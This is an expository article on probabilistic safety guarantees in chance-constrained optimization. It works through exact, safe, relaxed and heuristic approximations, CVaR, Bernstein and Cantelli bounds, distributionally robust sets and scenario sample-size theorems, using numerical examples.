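# What Happens to Probabilistic Safety Guarantees When Constraints Are Relaxed for Scale

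## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says and why the exact problem is rarely solved

A probabilistic safety guarantee states the maximum probability that a decision will break a rule. Planners and engineers use such guarantees when following the rule without exception would be too expensive or impossible. An electricity company cannot build enough power stations for every combination of cold weather and broken generators, so it limits the probability that demand exceeds available capacity. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, list similar limits on running out of stock in supply chains and on losing data packets in communication networks. In machine learning, the decision may be a policy, which determines how a robot or program chooses its actions.

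Finding exactly the best decision that meets such a guarantee is usually too hard for problems of realistic size, so people solve an easier problem instead. Whether the guarantee still holds for that solution depends on how the easier problem relates to the original.

### The chance constraint and its two probabilities

Let x stand for the decision and ξ for the random data, which nobody knows yet when choosing x. Write the rule as g(x, ξ) ≤ 0, so that a positive value of g means a violation. For the electricity company x is capacity, ξ is peak demand on a winter evening, and g(x, ξ) = ξ − x. The chance constraint is then

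P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

The violation level, ε, is the largest probability of a violation that the planner will accept. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give 0.05 or less as typical. The violation probability of a decision x is V(x) = P(g(x, ξ) > 0), the true probability that x breaks the rule on fresh data, and the chance constraint is equivalent to V(x) ≤ ε. The constraint limits how likely violations are, but not how large, so it treats a shortfall of one megawatt the same as a national blackout. Geng and Xie (2019) point out in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* that minimising a cost subject to V(x) ≤ ε is a deterministic problem. Every x has one definite V(x), even if nobody can compute it.

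A second probability is needed because planners seldom know the distribution of ξ and have to work from samples. Suppose the company sizes its capacity from a record of 300 past evenings. A different 300 evenings would have led to a different capacity, so both x and V(x) depend on which evenings were sampled. Planners can therefore promise only that V(x) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples. If ε = 0.05, the company runs short on at most one evening in twenty. β is an upper limit on the risk that the recorded evenings were so mild that the company built too little and runs short more often than that.

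For the people affected, a shortage lasts one evening, while a misleading record leads to a capacity that stays too small until the company changes it. The probability of a shortage, taken over both the record and the next evening, is at most ε + β, but this single figure does not show this difference. Both bounds also require the samples to be independent and to come from the same distribution as the future data, so neither applies if winters become colder.

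### One rule or several

Most systems have many rules at once. A power grid has a limit on every line, and a robot must keep clear of every obstacle. An individual chance constraint limits the violation probability of one rule, with its own level ε_i. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the decision breaks any of the m rules:

P(g₁(x, ξ) ≤ 0, …, g_m(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

If ten independent rules each hold with probability 0.95, all ten hold with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance of breaking at least one rule is therefore about 40%, eight times what a reader would expect after mistaking ten separate 5% bounds for one overall 5% bound.

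The usual repair is the union bound, under which the probability that at least one rule fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If the levels ε_i add up to at most ε, then every decision that meets all the individual constraints also meets the joint one. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, mentions the simplest choice, an equal split, which for ten rules and ε = 0.05 gives 0.005 each. This can be stricter than necessary. If the ten rules always fail together, the joint violation probability is also just 0.005, a tenth of what the planner was ready to accept. A planner can instead combine the rules into one by taking the maximum of the g_i. That leaves the guarantee unchanged, but Geng and Xie warn that the maximum may destroy a convenient structure in the original rules, such as linearity.

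Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating oil production when weather and demand were uncertain. A year later, Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced the present name in the title of *Chance-Constrained Programming*. They constrained each rule separately and neglected the dependence between the random quantities, according to *Summary of András Prékopa's Scientific Results* from RUTCOR, Rutgers University's operations research centre. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied the joint probability and found that, for many distributions of practical importance, the resulting constraint lacks the concavity on which most solution methods depend. The Hungarian mathematician András Prékopa gave the general formulation with dependent variables. He also established the main positive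 result in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming* (1971). For a wide class of distributions, including the normal, the logarithm of the joint probability is a concave function of x when the randomness enters only as thresholds that the decision must reach. The set of acceptable decisions is then convex.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Checking a proposed decision requires computing V(x), which is difficult even for simple rules. Suppose a weighted sum of independent quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1, must stay below a limit. V(x) is then the volume that a flat cut slices off a cube. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) cites Leonid Khachiyan's result that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute this volume to within an accuracy δ in time that grows polynomially with the number of dimensions and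 with ln(1/δ), which is roughly the number of correct digits. The set of acceptable decisions is convex here for ε below one half, so the difficulty lies entirely in computing V(x).

A planner can estimate V(x) by simulation, drawing many values of ξ and counting the violations. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so each further digit of accuracy takes about a hundred times as many draws. Nemirovski considers levels of 10⁻⁵ or less essential in engineering but of no interest in finance. At ε = 10⁻⁵, a decision exactly on the limit fails once in 100,000 draws on average. Estimating V(x) for that one decision with a relative standard error of 10% takes about ten million draws, and an optimiser may have to compare thousands of decisions.

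The other difficulty is that chance constraints often make the set of acceptable decisions non-convex. In a convex set, every point on the straight line between two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. If the cost is convex too, a solver that keeps improving its decision cannot get stuck at one that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give a non-convex example with two decision variables and nine possible outcomes for the random thresholds ω₁ and ω₂. The rules 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ ω₁ and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ ω₂ must hold together with probability at least 0.6. Their table of outcomes implies that the decision (0.55, 0.35) succeeds with probability 0.66 and the decision (0.50, 0.50) with probability 0.70, but their midpoint, (0.525, 0.425), succeeds with probability only 0.46. Each of the two decisions fails on a different group of outcomes, and the midpoint fails on both groups. *Chance-Constrained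 Set Multicover Problem* (2024) notes that, in general, the acceptable set may even be disconnected.

Nemirovski knows of essentially one generic case that avoids both difficulties, a single linear constraint with normally distributed data. If ε is at most one half, the chance constraint then becomes an ordinary convex constraint, which requires the mean of g plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation to be at most zero.

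The problem can be hard even when the probabilities are easy to compute. Suppose ξ takes N equally likely values. The planner must satisfy the rules for all but a fraction ε of them, and the hard part is choosing which ones to give up. With N = 100 and ε = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to pick five outcomes, and with N = 1,000 there are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to pick fifty. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report a proof by Luedtke and colleagues that this problem is NP-hard for joint constraints, meaning that an algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time would prove P = NP. This result concerns the worst case, and integer-programming solvers can solve many instances, including some large ones.

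Even a nearly optimal solution is hard to find in general. Geng and Xie cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within any constant factor of the best. Weijun Xie's *Relaxations and Approximations of Chance Constrained Stochastic Programs* (2017) shows that an efficient algorithm can achieve this for covering problems, in which a planner must buy enough of something to meet random requirements, if the planner lets the violation level rise by a constant factor. Someone who asked for a 5% chance of violation might then have to accept 10%.

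### Three operations that people call relaxing

Practitioners often say they have "relaxed" a chance constraint when they replace it with anything easier, so the word covers three different operations. Let F be the set of all decisions x with V(x) ≤ ε.

A *safe approximation*, which Nemirovski and Shapiro call a conservative approximation and others call an inner approximation, replaces F with a smaller set inside it. The guarantee therefore holds for any decision the solver returns from that set, even if it stops early at a mediocre one, and nobody has to compute V(x) afterwards. However, the best decision in F may lie outside the smaller set, leaving the planner with a worse objective value, and the smaller set may even be empty. The proof that the set lies inside F also rests on assumptions, often that the components of ξ are independent, and the guarantee can fail if they don't hold.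 Bounds based on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst ε fraction of cases, are safe approximations.

A *relaxation* in the strict sense replaces F with a larger set that contains it. The minimum cost over the larger set cannot exceed the true minimum, so it gives the planner a lower bound on the cost of any safe decision. The decision that attains this bound may lie outside F, and it tends to, because decisions that break the rule more often usually cost less.

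The set defined by a *heuristic approximation* is not proven to contain F or to lie inside it, so it may exclude some safe decisions and include some unsafe ones. The solution may well be safe, but the planner has to establish that separately for that particular decision. Sampled constraints are harder to classify. Nemirovski points out that the set they define can contain unsafe decisions with probability 1, however many samples the planner draws. Under suitable conditions, the optimal solution of the sampled problem is still safe with confidence 1 − β, but this guarantee does not extend to every decision that satisfies the samples.

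### A running example

A problem with one variable illustrates these sets. Let ξ be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose we want the smallest margin x such that P(ξ > x) ≤ 0.05. For example, ξ could be the amount by which demand exceeds its forecast, and x could be reserve capacity. Here V(x) = 1 − Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The solution to the exact problem is x ≈ 1.645, and F consists of all margins at least that large.

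A planner who requires x ≥ 2 is using a safe approximation. The violation probability is about 0.023, and the margin is 22% larger than necessary.

Suppose the planner instead requires only that the mean of ξ be at most x. The mean is 0, so the smallest allowed margin is x = 0. Demand exceeds this margin half the time, ten times as often as the original constraint permitted. For this distribution, the mean constraint is a relaxation in the strict sense, because it allows every margin the original constraint allows (1.645 and above) as well as smaller ones. For other distributions, the mean constraint can be stricter. If ξ were 1,000 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, a margin of 0 would satisfy the chance constraint, but the mean constraint would require a margin of at least 10. Without knowledge of the distribution, a limit on the mean is therefore only a heuristic. Limits on expected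 cost in reinforcement learning have the same problem.

The shortcut of replacing random quantities with their expected values is nearly as old as chance constraints. Madansky (1960) examined it in *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty*, alongside the opposite habit of planning with pessimistic estimates. According to RUTCOR, Prékopa and three colleagues modelled a five-year plan for Hungary's electricity sector. When they used expected values, the cheapest plan met the joint constraint with a probability of only 10%. A plan with 95% reliability cost hardly any more but was significantly different.

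## Replacing the chance constraint with a stricter convex one

A planner who cannot compute V(x) can instead find an upper bound on it that is easier to compute and require that bound to be at most ε, which guarantees that V(x) is also at most ε. Nemirovski and Shapiro developed a general method for building bounds that make this constraint convex in x. Most safe approximations in common use are special cases of their method or closely related to it.

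### From a step to a convex curve

V(x) is the expected value of an indicator, which equals 1 when g(x, ξ) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The jump at zero is what makes the problem non-convex. Suppose we replace the indicator with a convex function ψ that is never negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 to the right of zero. This function lies on or above the indicator everywhere. So does the stretched version ψ(z/t) for any t > 0, because dividing z by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Putting g(x, ξ) in place of z and taking expectations gives

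V(x) ≤ E[ψ(g(x, ξ)/t)] for every t > 0.

The chance constraint therefore holds if the right-hand side is at most ε for even one value of t. Multiplying by t and searching for the best value gives the constraint

inf over t > 0 of { t·E[ψ(g(x, ξ)/t)] − tε } ≤ 0.

Multiplying by t makes tψ(z/t) convex in z and t together. If g is convex in x for every ξ, the whole expression is convex in x and t together, so a solver can optimize over both at once. Nemirovski and Shapiro credit János Pintér with an earlier version that used an exponential ψ and required fixing the scale t in advance.

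### The hinge function gives CVaR

The lower ψ lies, the better the bound. A convex function never falls below its tangents, and the tangent to ψ at zero is 1 + az for some slope a > 0. Since ψ is also never negative, it lies on or above max(1 + az, 0), which itself meets all the requirements. The slope drops out because t rescales z anyway. The hinge function max(1 + z, 0) therefore gives the tightest bound in the whole class. With τ = −t, the constraint becomes

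CVaR(g) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(g(x, ξ) − τ, 0)]/ε } ≤ 0.

The minimising τ is the (1 − ε)-quantile of g, the level that g exceeds with probability ε if its distribution is continuous. The second term adds the average excess over that level, so the sum is the average of g in its worst ε fraction of cases. The chance constraint requires only the quantile to be at most zero. The CVaR constraint is stricter because the average over those cases cannot be smaller than the quantile.

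In the running example, CVaR requires a margin equal to the average of ξ over its worst 5%, which is the standard normal density at 1.645 divided by 0.05, or 2.063. The true violation probability at that margin is 0.0196. The margin is 25% larger than it needs to be for the 0.05 probability the planner was ready to accept.

CVaR can also reject a decision that satisfies the chance constraint. Suppose a rule fails by 0.5 with probability 0.04 and otherwise holds with 0.5 to spare. V(x) is 0.04, within the limit of 0.05, but the average over the worst 5% of cases is (0.04 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5)/0.05 = 0.3, which is above zero. If we multiply the slack in the safe cases by four, from 0.5 to 2, the average falls to exactly zero and the decision passes, although the rule still fails in the same cases. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (Jiang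 and Chen, 2026) studies this effect for random data with finitely many outcomes. It proves that some choice of scales recovers the exact optimum whenever the best decision satisfies the rule with room to spare in outcomes whose total probability is above 1 − ε. Finding the best scales is NP-hard, so the paper uses heuristics. Any choice of scales is still safe, because scaling doesn't change the underlying chance constraint.

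### The exponential function gives the Bernstein bound

The expectation of the hinge can be hard to compute. Many constraint functions have the form g(x, ξ) = g₀(x) + ξ₁g₁(x) + … + ξ_d g_d(x), with d separate sources of randomness. The expectation of a hinge of this sum is a d-dimensional integral, and Nemirovski and Shapiro knew of no efficient way to compute it, even when the random variables are independent and have simple distributions.

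Choosing ψ(z) = e^z avoids the integral. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations. Let Λ_j(s) = ln E[e^(sξ_j)], which involves one variable at a time. Taking logarithms of the bound and multiplying by t gives the Bernstein approximation:

inf over t > 0 of { g₀(x) + Σ_j tΛ_j(g_j(x)/t) − t ln ε } ≤ 0.

For a standard normal variable, Λ(s) = s²/2, so the running example requires x ≥ 1/(2t) + t ln 20. The best t is about 0.41, which gives a margin of √(2 ln 20), or 2.448. The violation probability is then 0.0072, and the margin is 49% larger than necessary. But the constraint is explicit and convex, and its size does not grow as ε shrinks.

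Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the method on a portfolio of 64 risky assets and cash. They maximised the profit target that the portfolio would miss with probability at most 0.05. The Bernstein solution had a target of 5.86% and missed it in 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, a twenty-fifth of the permitted risk. They then solved the same approximation with the permitted risk ε raised to 0.3 and checked the result by simulation. The target rose to 6.89% and the observed risk to 0.043, with an upper confidence bound of 0.050. No theorem about the approximation guarantees the 5% level for this second portfolio, so only the simulation supports that guarantee.

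The loss in objective value is usually smaller in more recent benchmarks, though still noticeable. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on knapsack, matching and shortest-path problems under five distributions. The safe approximations, one based on CVaR and one on normal distributions with a union bound, gave objective values several percent worse than those of the best solutions found.

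### Cantelli's inequality needs only a mean and a variance

The parabola (1 + z)² also lies on or above the indicator, although it rises again to the left of −1. Its expectation depends only on the mean and variance of g. If g has mean −m, with m > 0, and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives

V(x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + m²).

This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. The right-hand side is at most ε when m ≥ σ√((1 − ε)/ε), so the planner has to keep the mean of g at least √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations below zero. For ε = 0.05 this multiplier is √19, and the margin in the running example is 4.359, more than two and a half times as large as necessary. Demand exceeds this margin with probability 0.0000065, or about once in 150,000 evenings. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same condition to train policies.

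Knowing more about the distribution can allow a much smaller margin. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) calls Cantelli's inequality excessively conservative for many applications and recommends the tightest inequality whose assumptions the distribution meets. If the density has a single peak, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9 at the small violation levels that matter in practice, which reduces the margin in the running example from 4.359 to 2.809.

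The ranking of the methods stays the same at smaller violation levels, but the distances between them change a great deal. For the normal distribution of the running example:

| Constraint | What the planner must know | Margin at ε = 0.05 | True violation probability | Margin ÷ exact margin at ε = 0.05 | at ε = 0.001 | at ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | full distribution | 1.645 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
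| CVaR | full distribution | 2.063 | 0.0196 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Bernstein | Λ for each independent variable | 2.448 | 0.0072 | 1.49 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Cantelli | mean and variance | 4.359 | 0.0000065 | 2.65 | 10.2 | 74.1 |

### Several rules at once

For a joint constraint, the planner can split ε with the union bound and then apply any of these approximations to each rule separately. In ten copies of the running example, splitting a total ε of 0.05 equally requires an exact margin of 2.576 for each copy. If the ten demands are independent, the smallest equal margin that satisfies the joint constraint is 2.568, so the union bound adds almost nothing to the margin. A margin of 1.645 would be enough if the ten demands always moved together.

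An uneven split can give a better objective value when satisfying some rules worsens the objective more than satisfying others. However, Nemirovski and Shapiro warn that letting the solver choose the shares ε_i along with x destroys the convexity of their approximation.

The alternative is to apply CVaR to the largest of the g_i, after multiplying each by a positive weight. The weights affect CVaR but not the chance constraint, and no single choice is best for every problem. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2022) gives examples in which each method finds no acceptable decision while the other is exact. In one, a single random quantity must stay below two limits, so both rules always fail together. If they fail with probability 0.03 and ε = 0.05, the joint constraint holds. The union bound needs a share of at least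 0.03 for each rule, which adds up to more than ε, so it finds no acceptable decision. CVaR with equal weights can find the optimum. The opposite example resembles the rule above that fails by 0.5 with probability 0.04. There, CVaR finds no acceptable decision for any weights, while the union bound becomes exact if nearly all of ε goes to the one rule that can fail.

### Guarding against a whole set of distributions

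All of this assumes that the planner knows the distribution of ξ or at least some of its features. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires V(x) ≤ ε for every distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. Cantelli's inequality already gives this guarantee for the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance, and the bound cannot be improved for that set. If the planner in the running example used a margin of 4 instead of 4.359, the violation probability could reach nearly 5.9%, because a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 can put almost 1/17 of its probability just above 4.

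Another popular set is the Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a distance θ of the recorded samples. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. A distribution breaks the constraint if it puts more than a fraction ε of its mass in the unsafe region, and moving the samples closest to that region produces such a distribution with the least movement. Chen and colleagues therefore accept a decision exactly when moving the nearest fraction ε of the samples to the unsafe region requires an average movement of at least θ, taken over all the samples. With 100 samples and ε = 0.05, the five samples nearest to the unsafe region must lie at an average distance of at least 20θ from it.

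The five nearest samples depend on x, so the exact version leads to a mixed-integer program. The usual convex substitute limits the worst-case CVaR over the ball. It counts the distance of an already unsafe sample as negative, which makes the constraint stricter than necessary. The substitute is exact if the best decision leaves every sample safe, or if ε is at most 1/N for N samples.

The guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β if the radius θ is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with probability 1 − β over the samples. This protection adds a large margin when ε is small. If the ball is centred on the standard normal distribution of the running example, the worst-case CVaR margin exceeds the ordinary one by θ/ε. A radius of 0.05 therefore adds 1 to the margin at ε = 0.05 and 50 at ε = 0.001.

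### How the price changes as the violation level shrinks

Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, analysed this extra cost as ε goes to zero. They considered problems, such as sizing factories or designing supply networks, in which the optimal cost grows at a regular rate as the reliability target rises. The extra cost depends on the tails of ξ. They call a distribution light-tailed if the probability of exceeding z falls exponentially in some power of z, as it does for normal and gamma distributions, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls only like z^(−a), where a is the tail index.

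For light tails, the relative extra cost of both CVaR and the union bound vanishes as ε shrinks. The table shows the same slow convergence for CVaR, from 25% to 5%. For heavy tails, the extra cost settles at a constant factor. For CVaR in capacity problems, this factor is a/(a − 1), where a is the tail index, so it is 1.5 when a = 3 and 2 when a = 2. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) derives the equivalent gap between CVaR and the quantile for Pareto tails. *Optimization under rare events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) found that, in a class of linear problems, CVaR is asymptotically optimal for light tails but not for heavy ones.

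The limits are only a rough guide at ordinary violation levels. In Deo and Murthy's transport problem, with reliability targets between 80% and 95%, the capacities under CVaR were about 1.12 times the optimal ones for gamma-distributed demand. For Pareto demand with index 3 they were 1.93 times the optimal ones, well above the limiting factor of 1.5. But in each case all the capacities were too large by nearly the same factor, so the planner can shrink the whole solution until V(x) reaches ε. This search removed between 50 and 120 percentage points of excess cost in the heavy-tailed case, but it requires an accurate way to evaluate V(x). When tails are heavy, the union bound may put capacity in the wrong places, and then shrinking everything in proportion may not lead to the optimum.

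Distributionally robust constraints can cost far more. For sets of distributions defined by moments or Wasserstein distance, Deo and Murthy proved that the cost grows at least roughly like a power of 1/ε, even if the true distribution has light tails and the cost under the exact constraint grows only like a power of ln(1/ε). Sets can also be defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly one distribution reweights another. With a radius of 0.1 and heavy-tailed demand, these sets led to decisions that cost 235% more than the optimum at a target of 95% and 9,067% more at 99.2%. A set that fixes the distribution of each component of ξ but allows any dependence between them keeps the extra cost within a constant factor. It is also easier to estimate from data because the planner does not need the joint distribution.

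### How the guarantee is lost in practice

When an input to one of these proofs is wrong, nothing in the solver's output will reveal that the guarantee has gone.

The most common case is probably CVaR computed from samples. *A q-Tsallis Safe Approximation for Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) states that an empirical CVaR of at most zero implies only that at most a fraction ε of the samples violate the constraint. If the planner in the running example has 20 samples, the worst 5% is a single observation, so the CVaR margin is the largest demand on record. With probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, all 20 demands fall below 1.645, and the true violation probability then exceeds 5%. The margin from the true CVaR would have kept it below 2%.

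Replacing the estimate with an upper confidence bound fixes this. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives such a bound for losses with a known maximum. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, by which the true cumulative distribution lies below the empirical one by at most √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) at every point, with probability at least 1 − β. The planner moves that much probability from the smallest losses to the maximum possible loss and computes CVaR for the result. If the amount moved is ε or more, the bound equals the maximum loss and is uninformative. For β = 0.01, this happens with 921 samples or fewer when ε = 0.05, and with up to about 2.3 million when ε = 0.001. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) has a sharper inequality for bounded losses, in which the CVaR itself replaces the full range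 of the loss. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) treats unbounded losses, but its proof has to control their exponential moments, which again requires light tails.

These bounds apply to a decision that the planner fixed before seeing the samples. If a solver chose x using the same samples, it will have favoured decisions whose losses happen to look small on them. The planner then needs either a bound that covers all decisions at once or a fresh set of samples. Dumouchelle and colleagues use fresh samples in the certified version of their method.

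Cantelli's inequality has the same problem when the mean and variance are estimated. Let ξ be 1,000 with probability 0.06 and 0 otherwise. The true moments give a margin of about 1,095. But there is a 29% chance that 20 samples are all 0, which makes the estimated mean, the estimated standard deviation and the margin 0 as well. The violation probability is then 6%.

*Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart, 2015) extends to several dimensions a version of Chebyshev's inequality that accounts for the estimation error and requires only independent samples from one distribution. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Based on Sample Statistics* (2023) derives a one-sided version for control problems. The probability in this bound is taken over both the samples and the new draw, so it corresponds to the single figure ε + β rather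 than to a separate confidence level for the samples actually observed. According to *Stochastic Optimal Control For Gaussian Disturbances with Unknown Mean and Variance* (2023), a bound of this type cannot certify violation levels below a threshold that depends on the number of samples.

The planner can also account explicitly for error in the estimated mean. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) uses a confidence interval that misses the true mean with probability at most δ. It requires the constraint to hold for every mean in the interval and tightens the violation level from ε to (ε − δ)/(1 − δ), which is 0.0404 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

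Assuming normal tails is a subtler mistake, because it can look harmless in a check at the 5% level and still fail at the much smaller levels that matter for safety. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact constraint for a linear rule with normal data, which at ε = 0.05 keeps the mean of g 1.645 standard deviations below zero. Suppose the data actually follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, scaled to the same variance. The true violation probability is then 3.3%, within the 5% limit. At ε = 0.001 it is 0.64%, more than six times the limit, and at ε = 0.00001 it is 0.26%, more than 250 times the limit.

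Without the normal assumption, a multiplier of 1.645 guarantees a violation probability of at most 12% for single-peaked distributions and 27% for arbitrary ones. A planner who needs 5% has to raise the multiplier to 2.809 for single-peaked distributions or 4.359 for arbitrary ones, or find evidence about the tails. The Bernstein bound also cannot be applied directly when tails are heavy, because Λ is then infinite. The returns in Nemirovski and Shapiro's portfolio were log-normal and had this problem, so they rounded each random return down to one of a finite number of values. This kept the approximation safe because lower returns could only make the profit target harder to reach.

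The guarantee can fail most badly when the disturbances are not independent. Suppose 100 disturbances each equal +1 or −1 with probability one half, and their sum may exceed a margin with probability at most ε = 0.05. If they are independent, the simplest version of the Bernstein bound gives a margin of √(2 ln 20) × √100, or about 24.5. If a common cause makes all 100 move together, the sum is either +100 or −100, and it exceeds that margin with probability 50%.

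When the planner knows the common causes, it is best to model them. Nemirovski and Shapiro wrote each asset's return as its own noise plus a weighted sum of eight shared factors. The returns were dependent, but the 72 underlying variables were independent, so the Bernstein bound remained valid. If the common causes are unknown, the planner needs a bound that holds under any dependence. For example, the CVaR of a sum is never larger than the sum of the CVaRs, which gives a margin of 100 for the 100 disturbances. This is four times the margin for independent disturbances, but no smaller margin would be safe if the disturbances can all move together.

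Even a validation test may require independent disturbances. In *On Safe Tractable Approximations of Chance Constrained Linear Matrix Inequalities*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski developed a test whose sample size does not depend on ε. It checks the solution against a much tighter limit, which the solution may break up to 40% of the time, so that violations are common enough to count. A theorem about sums of independent bounded or normal disturbances then implies that the solution breaks the real limit with probability at most ε. In their example, 4,541 samples are enough however small ε is, with a 10⁻⁸ risk of approving an unsafe solution. If the disturbances share a common cause, the theorem does not apply, and a solution can pass the test while breaking the real limit far more often than ε.

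## Replacing the distribution with sampled constraints: the scenario approach

The safe approximations above require some knowledge of the distribution, even if only its mean and variance. A planner who has nothing but a record of past cases can instead turn each case into an ordinary constraint and look for the cheapest decision that satisfies them all. This is the scenario approach. Given N independent draws ξ₁, …, ξ_N, called scenarios, the planner solves the scenario program:

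minimise the cost of x subject to g(x, ξ_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

If g is convex in x, this is an ordinary convex program, even when the chance constraint describes a non-convex set. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) derives how many scenarios are enough to keep the violation probability of the solution, x_N, below ε with high confidence.

In the running example, x_N is the largest of the N draws. It is too small exactly when all N draws fall below 1.645, which happens with probability 0.95^N. This was 36% for 20 draws, and it first drops below 1% at N = 90, so 90 scenarios are enough for ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01. The argument doesn't depend on the distribution being normal, so 90 draws are enough for any other distribution too. The drawback is a larger margin than necessary. Half the time, the largest of 90 normal draws exceeds 2.42, which is 47% above the exact margin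 and close to the Bernstein margin of 2.448.

### The theorem and the scenarios that matter

In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for a convex problem with d decision variables

P(V(x_N) > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i},

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent trials. With d = 1 it is (1 − ε)^N, as in the running example.

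One of their illustrations is the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. Three numbers describe the strip (its slope, height and width), so d = 3. For ε = 0.01 the sum is about 10⁻⁵. The strip therefore contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from, with confidence 0.99999, whatever that distribution is.

The proof depends on support scenarios, which are scenarios whose removal changes the solution. Most scenarios are not support scenarios. In the running example, only the largest draw is one, so the planner could delete the other 89 without changing the margin.

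Helly's theorem explains why a convex problem in d dimensions has at most d scenarios whose removal changes the solution. According to the theorem, if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 of those sets have no common point. No decision with a lower objective value than x_N satisfies all N constraints, because x_N is optimal. The set of these better decisions therefore has no point in common with all N constraint sets, and the theorem gives d + 1 sets with no common point. One of them must be the set of better decisions, because x_N lies in all the constraint sets. The remaining d constraints together rule out every better decision, so removing any other scenario does not change the solution.

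The bound follows from a counting argument. Suppose the problem is "fully supported", meaning that every sample has exactly d support scenarios. Let v be the violation probability of the solution obtained from only d scenarios. Adding N − d more scenarios leaves that solution unchanged only if it satisfies all of them, which has probability (1 − v)^{N−d}. Exactly one of the C(N, d) groups of d scenarios supports the final solution, so the average of C(N, d)(1 − v)^{N−d} must equal 1 for every N. Campi and Garatti showed that the only distribution of v with this property is P(v ≤ α) = α^d. Restricting the average to cases with v > ε then gives the binomial sum exactly. For problems that are not fully supported, the sum is an upper bound.

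An earlier bound, C(N, d)(1 − ε)^{N−d}, did not use the distribution of v. For ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁵ and d = 10, it requires 1,344 scenarios, while the theorem requires 581. For the strip, it gives a meaningless confidence of −47.4.

### How many scenarios a problem needs

A planner can find the smallest N for which the binomial sum is at most β, or use the simpler rule

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

which is always sufficient. *From Global to Local* (2026), for example, uses the simple rule to verify what a network has learned about the states a system can reach. The table compares the two.

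| Variables d | ε | β | Smallest N under the theorem | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 90 | 225 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 643 | 953 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 29,513 | 43,026 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | about 2.03 million | about 4 million |

Raising the confidence level by reducing β from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ only triples the number of scenarios in the running example, from 90 to 270. Reducing the violation level ε requires many more, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the level that Nemirovski considers essential in engineering, even this single-variable example needs about 460,000 scenarios.

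N also grows in proportion to the number of variables, which is the main obstacle to using the theorem at scale. The last row of the table has as many variables as a small neural network has weights. Constraints on a network's behaviour are generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem would not apply even with four million scenarios.

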